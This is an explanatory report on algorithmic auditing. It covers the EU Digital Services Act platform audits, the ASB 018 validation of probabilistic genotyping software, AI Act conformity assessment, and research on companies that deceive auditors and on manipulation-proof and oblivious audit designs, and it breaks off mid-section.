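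EY also limited what its audits covered. In its report on YouTube, it declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", partly because algorithms may not always work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. Holznagel calls this a white flag, since unpredictable behavior is a reason to test a system. The Commission's rules require tests of algorithms when an auditor has reasonable doubts about compliance. Holznagel questions how an auditor could have no doubts after so much research, journalism and whistleblowing about recommender systems.

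### The first 19 reports

The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits. X, formerly Twitter, chose FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, which also audits hiring software in New York. Earlier that year, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann had warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional auditors would standardize the work and displace more ambitious methods.

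Eighteen of the 19 services did not get a clean result. Compact's *From regulation to reality*, an article by practitioners who worked with most of the platforms, reports adverse or qualified opinions for all 18. An adverse opinion means the service did not comply, and a qualified opinion means it complied apart from stated exceptions. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) uses different categories, and its percentages imply 16 negative opinions and two services with no overall opinion. By both counts, the auditors were willing to criticize the clients who paid them.

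One failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so the opinion is a poor measure of how badly a service did. Booking.com and Google Search were both among the 18 services with negative opinions. In Zornetta's count, Booking.com complied with 33 of its 80 applicable duties and failed 17, and the auditor could not reach a conclusion on the other 30. Google Search complied fully with 32 of 34, partly with one, and failed one. Across all the services, KPMG classifies 72% of the conclusions on individual duties as positive, 17% as positive with comments and 11% as negative.

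Wikipedia was the exception, with a perfect score on 77 duties. One of them was to use the Commission's templates for transparency reports, although the legal act that set out those templates had not yet come into force.

The most important duties concern systemic risk. Each year a platform must assess how its service could spread illegal content or harm elections, public health, children or fundamental rights, and must take measures to reduce those risks. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* reviewed all 19 reports and found that most conclusions on these duties were positive or positive with comments. The auditors mainly checked that the platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to some measure. They seldom judged whether the platform had found the right risks or done enough about them.

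For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended clearer internal policies on when to do such an assessment. They did not say whether any particular feature should have had one. To do so, they would have had to decide what counts as critical.

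The DSA has many such terms, including "timely" and "frequently", and the auditors often let the platform define them. Under its contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, EY will not provide "opinions of legal interpretation". Holznagel found no instance in the Facebook audit where EY interpreted the law or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. Such an audit can show whether Meta follows its own rules, but not whether those rules satisfy the DSA.

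Zornetta blames the Commission because its rules set no common benchmarks. During the consultation, the large audit firms had objected that leaving the criteria to auditors would make audits harder to compare and could compromise the auditors' independence. Holznagel puts more of the responsibility on the auditors. He argues that the law is the standard, and that auditors can't assess compliance without deciding what the law requires, even if they reach different answers, as courts do.

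In 2023, CCIA Europe proposed a third approach, auditing only yes-or-no duties in the first years and adding the vaguer ones as regulators and courts clarified them. This would have avoided some of the poorly supported positive conclusions, but it would also have postponed any outside check on systemic risk, where the potential harm is greatest.

### No opinion during an investigation

Auditors gave no opinion on the main systemic-risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, because the Commission was already investigating these platforms. They also gave no opinion on some duties outside systemic risk. EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including those on manipulative design and the safety of minors, and KPMG reached no conclusion on six of TikTok's duties and 19 of AliExpress's.

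The auditors were following guidance from their industry group, the European Contact Group, whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. According to the guidance, the Commission may have important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects the firms also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

Holznagel doubts that auditors can legally skip duties that are under investigation. Article 37 contains no exception for them. An auditor might have an excuse if the platform had refused to cooperate, but EY wrote that Facebook had "cooperated fully". A need to protect sensitive information would justify redacting the public report but not skipping the audit.

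The auditors can cite the Commission's rules, which accept that an auditor will sometimes be unable to reach a conclusion. But in any audit, someone else might have better evidence. An auditor has to judge the evidence available to it, and in these audits it had a legal right to everything it needed from the platform. An investigation also suggests that something may be wrong, which would normally be a reason to examine the platform more closely.

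In 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. KPMG might have missed the problem in 2024 even if it had given an opinion, but the public got no independent opinion on the platform's systemic risks while the investigation continued.

### How X replaced its auditor

In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, partly over its handling of systemic risk. FTI Consulting, which did not follow the industry guidance, audited X's systemic-risk duties despite the proceedings. Its August 2024 report was the only one of the 19 with negative conclusions on systemic risk. Zornetta counts nine negative conclusions for X in total.

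FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from data but did not provide it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticized X for counting this policy only as a way to reduce risk, without also considering the risk of leaving the posts up.

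FTI was more specific than other auditors in some places. For example, it judged whether X's terms of service were clear by applying readability tests, and it named the benchmark it used. But it was not always strict. It concluded that X complied with its duty to give researchers access to public data, although the Commission had preliminarily found the opposite.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. In its implementation report, it cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. The Commission could well interpret the duties differently, but FTI had described basic omissions, and X could have produced the missing assessment under any interpretation.

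X then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. In the second round of reports, published in November 2025, BDO gave no conclusions on duties under investigation. Its other conclusions were all positive or positive with comments, according to KPMG. X had received nine negative conclusions the year before.

BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. This seems inconsistent with the Commission's rules, which allow a negative overall opinion only if at least one individual conclusion is negative. EY faced the same situation at Facebook and Instagram and issued no overall opinion.

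On December 5, 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. Among other breaches, X's public archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to access. The Commission's investigation into systemic risk was still open, and neither the Commission nor X's new auditor had given a verdict on the failures FTI reported.

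Changing auditors is legal, and some EU audit rules require it periodically to protect auditors' independence. Of the 19 original services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors after the first round. Albert argues that X picked a firm it could expect to withhold its opinion. X's motives aren't public, but the rules would allow a platform to choose an auditor for that reason. If the investigation and any appeals take years, an auditor could withhold its opinion each year until they end.

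### Different tests for the same duty

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors checked three duties at four platforms in the first round of audits. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not confirm that the settings worked all year |
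| Show no ads based on profiling to users who are, with reasonable certainty, minors | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in separating minors from adults, but gave no method or figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, leaving age detection unexamined |
| Do not target ads by profiling people on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Relied on contracts that make advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocks forbidden keywords |

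In the first row, the auditors asked three different questions. A setting can be easy to find but do nothing, or it can change today's recommendations but have no effect next month. EY audited both YouTube and Facebook and asked a harder question about YouTube, so the differences don't come only from having different auditors.

None of the tests in the last row would detect indirect targeting. An advertiser who can't select people with diabetes might still be able to select people who read about blood sugar monitors. The ad may then reach largely the same people, even though the targeting menu contains no health category and the ad contains no forbidden word.

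Solarova and colleagues also noticed that platforms seemed to fare worse when their auditors were candid. KPMG described the limits of its evidence and reached less favorable conclusions on TikTok, while EY gave YouTube positive conclusions without publishing figures to support them. This pattern comes from four reports, and the researchers saw only the public versions, so the confidential parts may contain more testing. The researchers also find it suspicious that the Facebook and Instagram reports are nearly identical, but Meta runs both services and may use many of the same systems for them.

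Auditors can find false explanations by testing how a platform behaves. TikTok, for example, offered users reasons why it had recommended a video. In an earlier study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. The reason was easy to understand but false, so an auditor who checked only that TikTok displayed one would have missed the error. Testing with a new account could have revealed it in an afternoon. By the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper, the feature had disappeared, so a later auditor could not have repeated the test.

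Solarova and colleagues recommend adding this kind of test to the existing audits. To check for profiling of minors, for example, researchers could create two sets of automated accounts with the same interests, one with stated ages of 14 to 17 and the other of 18 to 25. The accounts would watch videos for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the researchers would count the ads each account saw that matched its interests. If the younger accounts did not see significantly fewer such ads, Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

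That conclusion is too strong. A study with few accounts may find no significant difference even if one exists, and an ad can match a user's interests only because it matches the video being watched. The result would still be a good reason to investigate. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that automated accounts behave unlike real users, and that such studies are hard to replicate and can't assess matters such as a platform's security or staffing.

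*Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) suggests that auditors sample actual posts and assess them against the law. A sample taken before moderation shows what people upload, and one taken afterwards shows what the platform missed. The Commission's rules already require samples to be representative and free from the platform's interference. Holznagel mentions another practical test, used under an earlier German law, of reporting a large number of illegal posts and seeing how the platform responds.

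### What the audits exposed

The audits uncovered failures that outsiders would have struggled to find. Auditors of Zalando, a fashion retailer, applied the company's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from the ones it had published. Booking.com had misreported how many orders it received from governments about illegal products. LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the systems that produced its transparency report, so Deloitte couldn't verify the figures. Zornetta concludes from these cases that the public can't rely on platforms' reports about themselves, even when the law requires those reports.

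The reports also show how platforms interpret the law. Facebook defines "timely" handling of a user's complaint as handling it within 72 hours. It counts someone as a frequent poster of illegal content after seven violations in a year, and the first penalty is to block the content in the relevant country for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. Although Facebook's auditor did not challenge these definitions, critics and regulators can now do so.

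Compact also reports that platforms have hired compliance officers, given risk management a higher priority and delayed some new features. These observations come from people who advise or audit platforms, and hiring compliance staff is a typical symbolic response in Edelman's sense. The delays are better evidence of real change, because a company gives something up when it launches a feature later.

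In the second round, positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%, according to KPMG, one of the auditors. No service received a negative conclusion on its recommender systems, compared with 13% to 25% of services in the first round, depending on the duty. Platforms may well have fixed some of what the auditors criticized.

But the percentages leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion. BDO issued disclaimers on systemic risk where FTI had reached negative conclusions, so the share of negative conclusions would have fallen even if X had changed nothing. The second round also covered 23 services instead of 19. On some duties, results got worse. For example, platforms must promptly tell people what they decided about a reported post and how to appeal, and negative conclusions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%.

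Systemic risk remained the weak point. In the second round, auditors' conclusions on the duty to reduce such risks were positive in 30% of cases, positive with comments in 43% and negative in 9%. Auditors reached no conclusion in the rest. KPMG attributes the many comments to how broad and subjective the duty is, and says more guidance is needed.

The Commission has since addressed one of these risks by publishing guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, which give auditors a standard that the platforms didn't write. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most platforms now compare their own measures with the guidelines, based on the reports that had appeared by December 1, 2026.

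A platform doesn't have to act on an audit, even when the standard is clear. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub noncompliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Scott and Jahangir caution that the audit reports show only how companies perform against the risks named in the law, not whether users are safe.

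Financial penalties have come from the Commission's own investigations. Its DSA fines totaled €870 million by December 2026, with 86% of that from AliExpress and Temu, another Chinese marketplace (Scott, 2026, *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*). On December 4 the Commission invited comments on how well the DSA works, including how companies comply and what role outside groups should have in enforcement. The Commission could use this review to decide whether auditors may withhold opinions during an investigation, which it had not formally addressed when Albert wrote a year earlier.

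## An audit standard for DNA-matching software

Auditors of hiring software and online platforms had few agreed benchmarks, and a common response to their weak reports is to call for better standards, meaning published requirements for how to carry out an audit. Crime laboratories in the United States have had such a standard since 2020 for probabilistic genotyping software, which estimates how strongly a DNA sample from several people points to a particular suspect. Five laboratory audits of this software are public, so outsiders can compare the standard's aims with what laboratories did.

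### What the software calculates

A swab from a gun may contain DNA from several people. The laboratory measures it at a set of points on the genome where people often differ. Each person has at most two variants, called alleles, at each point, so six alleles at one point suggest at least three people. This count is unreliable because people, especially relatives, share alleles, faint alleles can go undetected, and the equipment produces false signals. *United States v. Ortiz*, a 2024 federal court opinion, calls the number of contributors "an analyst's best guess". The analyst enters that guess into the software, which searches for the combinations of DNA profiles that best explain the measurements.

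The main result is a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the measurements if the suspect contributed) ÷ (probability of the measurements if an unknown person contributed instead)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed DNA, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The ratio multiplies the odds based on the other evidence, so a ratio of 1,000 does not mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the suspect's DNA is there. If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10, a chance of about 9%. The ratio also doesn't show how or when the DNA got onto the gun.

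Even a correct calculation will sometimes implicate the wrong person. If the software's statistical model is right, no more than one in 1,000 randomly chosen non-contributors should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. A laboratory can test this, and if clearly more than that do, the model is probably wrong for that kind of sample.

Each laboratory has to run such tests before using the software in criminal cases, because the results depend on its equipment and analysts as well as the code. In an internal validation, the laboratory mixes DNA from known people, runs the mixtures through the software and counts the errors. It does this to establish an operational range, meaning the kinds of samples for which it has shown that the software works. The range might include mixtures of DNA from four people but not six.

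### Five audits that could all pass

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treat these validations as audits, although a laboratory that checks software it wants to use has a stake in the result. They compared five reports with the *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), known as ASB 018, from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' Standards Board.

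Two of the reports came from New York City and one each from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. All five concern STRmix, a program that its developers say 91 US laboratories use. The researchers listed every mandatory requirement, marked by the word "shall", and looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy it. They read ambiguous wording as permissively as possible, and on that reading all five audits complied. But the audits fell short of the standard's aims at each of the five stages examined: scope, choice of criteria, testing, judgment and communication.

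Under ASB 018, an audit should cover the analyst's inputs as well as the software. Palm Beach and Maryland instead entered the true number of contributors, which no analyst knows in a real case. Using the true number can hide large errors. In New York's 2021 tests, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software then missed some of the real contributors. In Colorado, the developer supplied the summary and data files, so the laboratory's analysts may not have made the estimates.

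The laboratories also rarely said in advance what performance they would accept. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the laboratory concluded that STRmix had performed "as expected". A defense lawyer might find 1.3% too high, but Maryland had set no limit for either error rate. Other reports used words such as "high", "close" and "intuitive".

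The laboratories often tested the software on few samples or easy ones. All five checked accuracy only on samples containing one person's DNA, although simple two-person mixtures are also suitable under ASB 018. To check whether repeated runs gave similar ratios, Maryland used one four-person sample, and New York used eight samples in 2021. Palm Beach relied partly on its tests of an earlier version of STRmix.

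The most serious gap was that no laboratory used the errors it found to define kinds of samples on which analysts should not use the software. New York's first report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". New York's 2021 report argued that a "trained analyst" would notice strange intermediate results and correct them, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts do. Colorado advised its analysts to "exhibit caution". Some laboratories chose to report ratios within a certain range, such as 0.001 to 1,000, as inconclusive. That prevents weak false matches from reaching a jury, but not a false match with a ratio of a million.

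New York's phrase is statistically defensible, since even a correct model produces some false positives. But a jury needs to know how often they occur in samples like the one in the case, and the published reports are little help to outsiders on that point. They describe the proportions of the test mixtures as "varying", often without giving the range. New York's first report shows several false positives in a plot but doesn't give the exact ratios.

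### How little "consider" and "address" require

Jin and colleagues attribute these gaps largely to the wording of ASB 018. The table shows the least a laboratory could do and still comply with the standard under their permissive reading.

| What ASB 018 requires | What was enough to comply |
|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Some discussion of each, with no required level of performance |
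| "Consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors | Some discussion of the effect on any aspect of the software's behavior |
| Evaluate inputs that users change from run to run | Any experiment that changes one input |
| Perform "sufficient studies" to address variability | A test of two samples that captures one source of variability |
| Evaluate suitable sample types and numbers for the intended use | A claim that the samples were suitable |

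The AAFS Standards Board acknowledges that its standard sets no minimum number of studies or samples. The standard also lets the laboratory's own DNA technical leader approve the documents that demonstrate compliance.

AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018*, a separate document from the standard, states most clearly that a validation should define which DNA profiles the software can handle. But AAFS warns in it that its factsheets are not meant to interpret any part of a standard, so a laboratory can ignore the statement and still comply. The warning also slightly weakens the researchers' case, because they relied on the factsheet to work out the standard's aims.

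Laboratories have good reasons to want flexibility, since they use different equipment and a laboratory that never analyzes five-person mixtures shouldn't have to test them. Jin and colleagues accept this and would let each laboratory choose its own range of samples and acceptable error rates, but require it to state them clearly enough that the software could fail. SWGDAM, an FBI-sponsored group of forensic laboratories, has also drafted minimum requirements in its *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*.

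All five audits complied partly because of the permissive reading, and a stricter assessor might have failed some of them. At least one laboratory did not assume it complied. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* lists ASB 018 as only partly implemented from October 2023 to May 2025, with a clause on documentation among those outstanding. Two of the researchers, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, have testified for defendants in cases about this kind of software, so they are not neutral either.

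Three of the five reports were also older than the standard, and only Maryland's claimed to comply with it. The older audits can't fairly be faulted for not following it, but if they already satisfied it, laboratories could comply without changing anything. ASB 018 only advises laboratories to review their earlier validations. During drafting, a commenter objected that the standard would not apply retroactively (AAFS Standards Board, 2018).

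### What judges make of compliance

Before a US federal jury hears expert evidence, the judge must decide whether the method behind it is reliable enough. Judges consider error rates, peer review and whether standards govern the method, among other factors. In *United States v. Anderson*, an illegal gun possession case, Brann (2023) admitted evidence from TrueAllele, a competitor of STRmix. The software had produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Brann counted TrueAllele's compliance with ASB 018 and the SWGDAM guidelines in favor of admitting the evidence. TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics (2023), has published its own account of that compliance.

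An appeals court upheld the decision in March 2026. Bove (2026), in *United States v. Anderson*, gave five reasons for finding TrueAllele reliable, including standards, and wrote that judging reliability is not "a check-the-box exercise". The government had also identified 42 validation studies, so the evidence might well have been admissible without ASB 018. The five audits above concern different software, but they show that a laboratory can comply with ASB 018 after quite limited testing. A judge should therefore give compliance little weight without looking at the tests.

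Validation has protected defendants when a laboratory set a definite limit. The San Diego police laboratory had validated STRmix for up to five contributors. Its analyst decided that the DNA on a gun came from five people and calculated a ratio of 542 million for the defendant, Francisco Ortiz. The judge found a significant likelihood that six or more people had contributed, partly because a mother and daughter had been in the car with the gun and would share alleles. In the laboratory's own validation, the analyst had misjudged the number of contributors for 45% of five-person mixtures.

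Prosecutors argued that the result was reliable even if the number of contributors was wrong. The judge asked why the laboratory's manual called six-person samples unsuitable for comparison if the number didn't matter, and he excluded the evidence. The opinion on FindLaw also describes *United States v. Williams* (2019), in which a judge excluded results from a program called Bullet. The laboratory had validated Bullet for four contributors, and the prosecution could not reliably show that the sample had no more than four.

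In 2025 a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six relatives had used. According to *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a summary by Hausman, Pollock and other lawyers for defense groups, the judge cited gaps in the laboratory's capabilities and also found the evidence irrelevant because nobody disputed that the defendant's DNA was on his own comforter. The government appealed. Other challenges have failed. In *State v. Caneiro*, Lemieux (2025) rejected a challenge to STRmix evidence in New Jersey.

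In *Ortiz* and *Williams*, the defense could compare the sample with a limit on the number of contributors. Such a challenge is harder when a laboratory reports its errors but sets no limit. ASB 018 therefore gives laboratories a reason to be vague, much as New York's hiring law gives employers a reason not to publish a bad audit.

### Conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives standards a larger role. It uses two main lists to class AI systems as high-risk. One covers sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. The other covers products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts, when AI is a safety component or is itself the product. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market.

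For nearly all the listed uses, the provider assesses itself, with no outside body involved. It checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise they need an outside assessor, called a notified body. AI in regulated products goes through the existing procedure for the product, which may also require an outside assessor.

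Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards organizations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed one in the EU's *Official Journal*, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Vague wording in a standard could therefore do more damage in Europe than in an American courtroom, where compliance is one factor among several and the defense can call its own expert.

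The AI Act is already stricter than ASB 018 in one respect. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, whereas the term "predetermined specifications" appears only in a definition in ASB 018. But the AI Act requires only that the thresholds be "appropriate" to the system's purpose. If the harmonised standards don't explain how to choose them, a provider could pick an easy threshold, meet it, and approve its own work.

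The EU has postponed these duties, partly because the standards were late. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The new date for AI in regulated products is August 2, 2028. Nobody can yet say how well the assessments work in practice.

### Certifying a process or testing a system

Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews a company uses to manage AI. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the organizations that issue these certificates, including the competence of their auditors. It should make careless certification less likely, but even a competent auditor is assessing how the company manages AI, so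 the certificate doesn't establish that any particular product is accurate or fair.

A certifier reviewing a company that sells hiring software might confirm that a named manager is responsible for bias tests, that staff run them every quarter, and that the company keeps the results. A tester would run applications through the software and check whom it rejects. The company could satisfy the certifier but fail the tester's check if its quarterly tests use unrepresentative applicants. Similarly, a certifier could confirm that Maryland's laboratory had documented and approved its validation without deciding whether a false negative rate of 16% is acceptable.

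Testing alone has weaknesses too. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that an attacker can tamper with training data in ways that testers can't detect in the finished model. An auditor who examines how the company collected and protected its data is more likely to find the problem. A test result is also weak evidence about a system that the company later changes, while a good process should trigger a new test. An assessment should therefore include both testing and a review of the company's processes, with the auditor free to repeat the company's tests.

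### Firmer criteria, or a permanent board

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes the criterion audit as a way to make audits more rigorous. The auditor turns a law or standard into a public list of conditions clear enough to check against evidence. The system passes only if it meets all of them, and the auditor publishes the outcome. For DNA software, one condition, which Maryland's audit would apparently have failed, might be that the laboratory stated before testing the highest false positive rate it would accept for four-person mixtures.

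The auditor can test the system directly or verify tests that the company has done. The framework favors verification, which is cheaper and keeps auditors from judging their own tests. But the company then chooses the tests, and an auditor may correctly verify a weak one. Some of the framework's criteria are also loose. Its version for New York's hiring law calls for "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", which leaves about as much to judgment as "sufficient studies" does in ASB 018.

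Precise conditions can also turn an audit into a checklist, and they can't make up for gaps in the underlying law, such as the lack of a passing score in New York's. Competition among auditors is another problem, because a company can choose the auditor with the easiest criteria, so a strict auditor risks losing business. The framework's creators acknowledge this pressure. They all worked for BABL AI, an auditing company, which gave them a commercial interest in audits but also direct experience of the market.

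Manheim and colleagues want an independent board to keep revising AI audit standards, as boards do in accounting. They argue that fixed standards soon become outdated. ChatGPT, for example, moved to a new underlying model and began handling images within about a year. DNA-matching software changes more slowly, but Palm Beach had a similar problem when it relied on tests of an older STRmix version. Under their proposal, auditors would report a failure even if the company fixed it during the audit, and would disclose any confidentiality agreement that restricts what they can say.

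But forensic science already had a standards board when it produced ASB 018. The AAFS Standards Board is accredited, and its drafting groups are open to anyone with a material interest. Jin and colleagues recommend involving more people who don't use the software, especially defense lawyers, because laboratories naturally prefer standards that fit their existing work. Manheim and colleagues recognize the risk that industry will capture a board, and want the public and people harmed by AI to take part. They also want companies to have an active role so that companies will accept the results, but that role gives companies a chance to weaken the requirements. Frequent revisions would give companies more chances to do so and make audits from different years harder to compare.

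A board would not decide what happens after a bad result either. Manheim and colleagues think audits should establish the facts and leave regulators and lawmakers to decide what to require. San Diego's limit of five contributors helped Ortiz because a judge enforced it.

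## Experiments with companies that mislead their auditor

If a company can tell which queries to its software come from an auditor, the software may answer them differently from its customers' queries. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, which ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the terms Japanese regulators searched for in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators' searches then looked clean, although Meta had not started checking advertisers systematically.

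Researchers have simulated companies that mislead their auditors to find out which audits would catch them. These experiments show what is possible but don't measure how often companies do it. They cover deception by the company, which is a separate problem from AI models recognizing tests on their own.

### What more queries can and cannot fix

Suppose that hiring software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, and an auditor tests it with invented applications. A standard formula gives the number of queries the auditor needs for each group:

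queries per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For rates of 50% and 40%, the answer is about 385.

Now suppose the company recognizes some of the queries and selects women at the same rate as men in its answers to them. The auditor then measures a smaller gap, and the number of queries needed to detect it grows with the square of the factor by which it shrank.

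| Share of queries the company recognizes | Women's measured rate | Measured impact ratio | Queries needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.80 | About 385 |
| Half | 45% | 0.90 | About 1,560 |
| Nine in ten | 49% | 0.98 | About 39,200 |
| All | 50% | 1.00 | No number is enough |

Even an auditor who can send the extra queries only measures the wrong gap more precisely. If the company recognizes half the queries, the auditor will measure a ratio of about 0.90 whether it sends 1,560 queries or a million.

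Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated developers who sometimes reported a model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The researchers trained neural networks to spot the substitutions. With only the yes-or-no answers, these detectors did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power they had. Access to the models' scores and internal calculations raised the average result to roughly 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

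When the model's answers were genuine and the task was to measure the gap between two groups, more queries helped a lot but access to the internals made little difference. So an auditor may need deeper access mainly to check whether the answers are genuine. The models in these two tests were tiny, with five inputs each, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial systems.

### Manipulation-proof audits

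A company can also answer every query honestly and then change its software after the audit. To cover this, Yan and Zhang (2022) proposed in *Active Fairness Auditing* that audits be manipulation-proof, meaning that the estimate would still be right, within a chosen margin of error, for any model the company could switch to without changing its answers to the auditor's queries. The company has to keep those answers the same because the auditor could repeat the queries.

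An accurate audit may not meet this standard. Suppose 2,000 women apply for jobs, and the auditor tests the software on 1,000 of them and finds that it selects 400. The estimated selection rate of 40% is probably close to the true rate that day. But the company could then install a model that gives the same answers for those 1,000 women and rejects all the others, which would cut the women's selection rate to 20%.

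Whether the company can do this depends on how flexible its models are. A simple scoring formula has few numbers to adjust, so a change that affects many other applicants will probably change some of the audited answers too. Large neural networks can fit almost any pattern of answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proved that no method of choosing queries works better than picking them at random if a model can fit every pattern.

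Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far such a company can still widen the gap in selection rates. If the auditor checks *B* people, the company can widen it by at least (*N* − *B*) ÷ *s*, where *N* is the number of people whose results it would reverse to make the gap as wide as possible, and *s* is the size of the larger group. If the company selects 50% of 1,000 men and 40% of 1,000 women, *N* is 900, the 500 rejected men plus the 400 selected women. If the auditor checks 300 people, the company can still widen the gap by at least 60 percentage points, even if those 300 were the best possible choice.

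Few employers would want to do that, since they would be selecting people almost entirely by sex. The formula gives a worst case because it leaves out the company's interest in good decisions. When Verma and colleagues tested ordinary models on data about students, borrowers and defendants, the company had less room to mislead the auditor than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced that room further but didn't eliminate it.

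The definition also assumes that auditors and customers use the same model. A company that runs one version for auditors and another for customers could pass a manipulation-proof audit, because the audit would correctly describe a model that no customer uses.

To detect altered answers, an auditor needs an independent idea of what the answers should be. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) gave the auditor a set of cases with known correct answers. A company that alters its answers to look fair will usually get more of these cases wrong. The auditor has to keep the cases secret, because a company that knows what the auditor would find plausible can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

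Even with secret data, the simulated companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Audits of up to 5,000 cases solved the problem in only one of four setups, where the model had to tell whether a person in a photograph was smiling. Models can do this accurately, so extra mistakes stand out. The method is poorly suited to hiring because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

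### Hiding the auditor's questions

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues tried to stop the company from learning which queries matter. Their oblivious audit has three steps:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a long list of cases.
2. The company runs its model on every case and makes a cryptographic commitment to the answers, so that the auditor would notice if it changed them later.
3. The auditor picks cases from the list at random and fetches only those answers. It uses private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries in a database without revealing to the database's owner which ones.

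The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit, which should make the method easier for companies to accept. But a regulator must be able to force the company to take part, and the cases on the list must resemble those the company handles. The auditor also needs to know the model's true answers to a few of the cases, for example from using the public service, so that it can catch the company if any of those answers have been changed.

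In an ordinary audit, a company can cheat with very few changes. The minimum is the size of the gap it wants to hide multiplied by the number of people in the smaller group. With 200 men and 200 women, hiding one percentage point takes two false answers. In an oblivious audit, the company has to change answers throughout the list. It also has to overcorrect, because the auditor's random sample may happen to look less fair than the list as a whole. The chance of catching it is

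1 − (1 − *q* × *m* ÷ *N*)^*k*

where *m* ÷ *N* is the share of answers the company changed, *k* is the number of cases with known answers, and *q* is the chance that the company doesn't recognize such a case.

Godinot and colleagues trained models on three real datasets and calculated the chance of catching a company trying to pass with twice the permitted gap. The table shows four of their seven comparisons, with 50 known answers and *q* at 0.8. These figures come from the formula, and nobody ran the audits against a live opponent.

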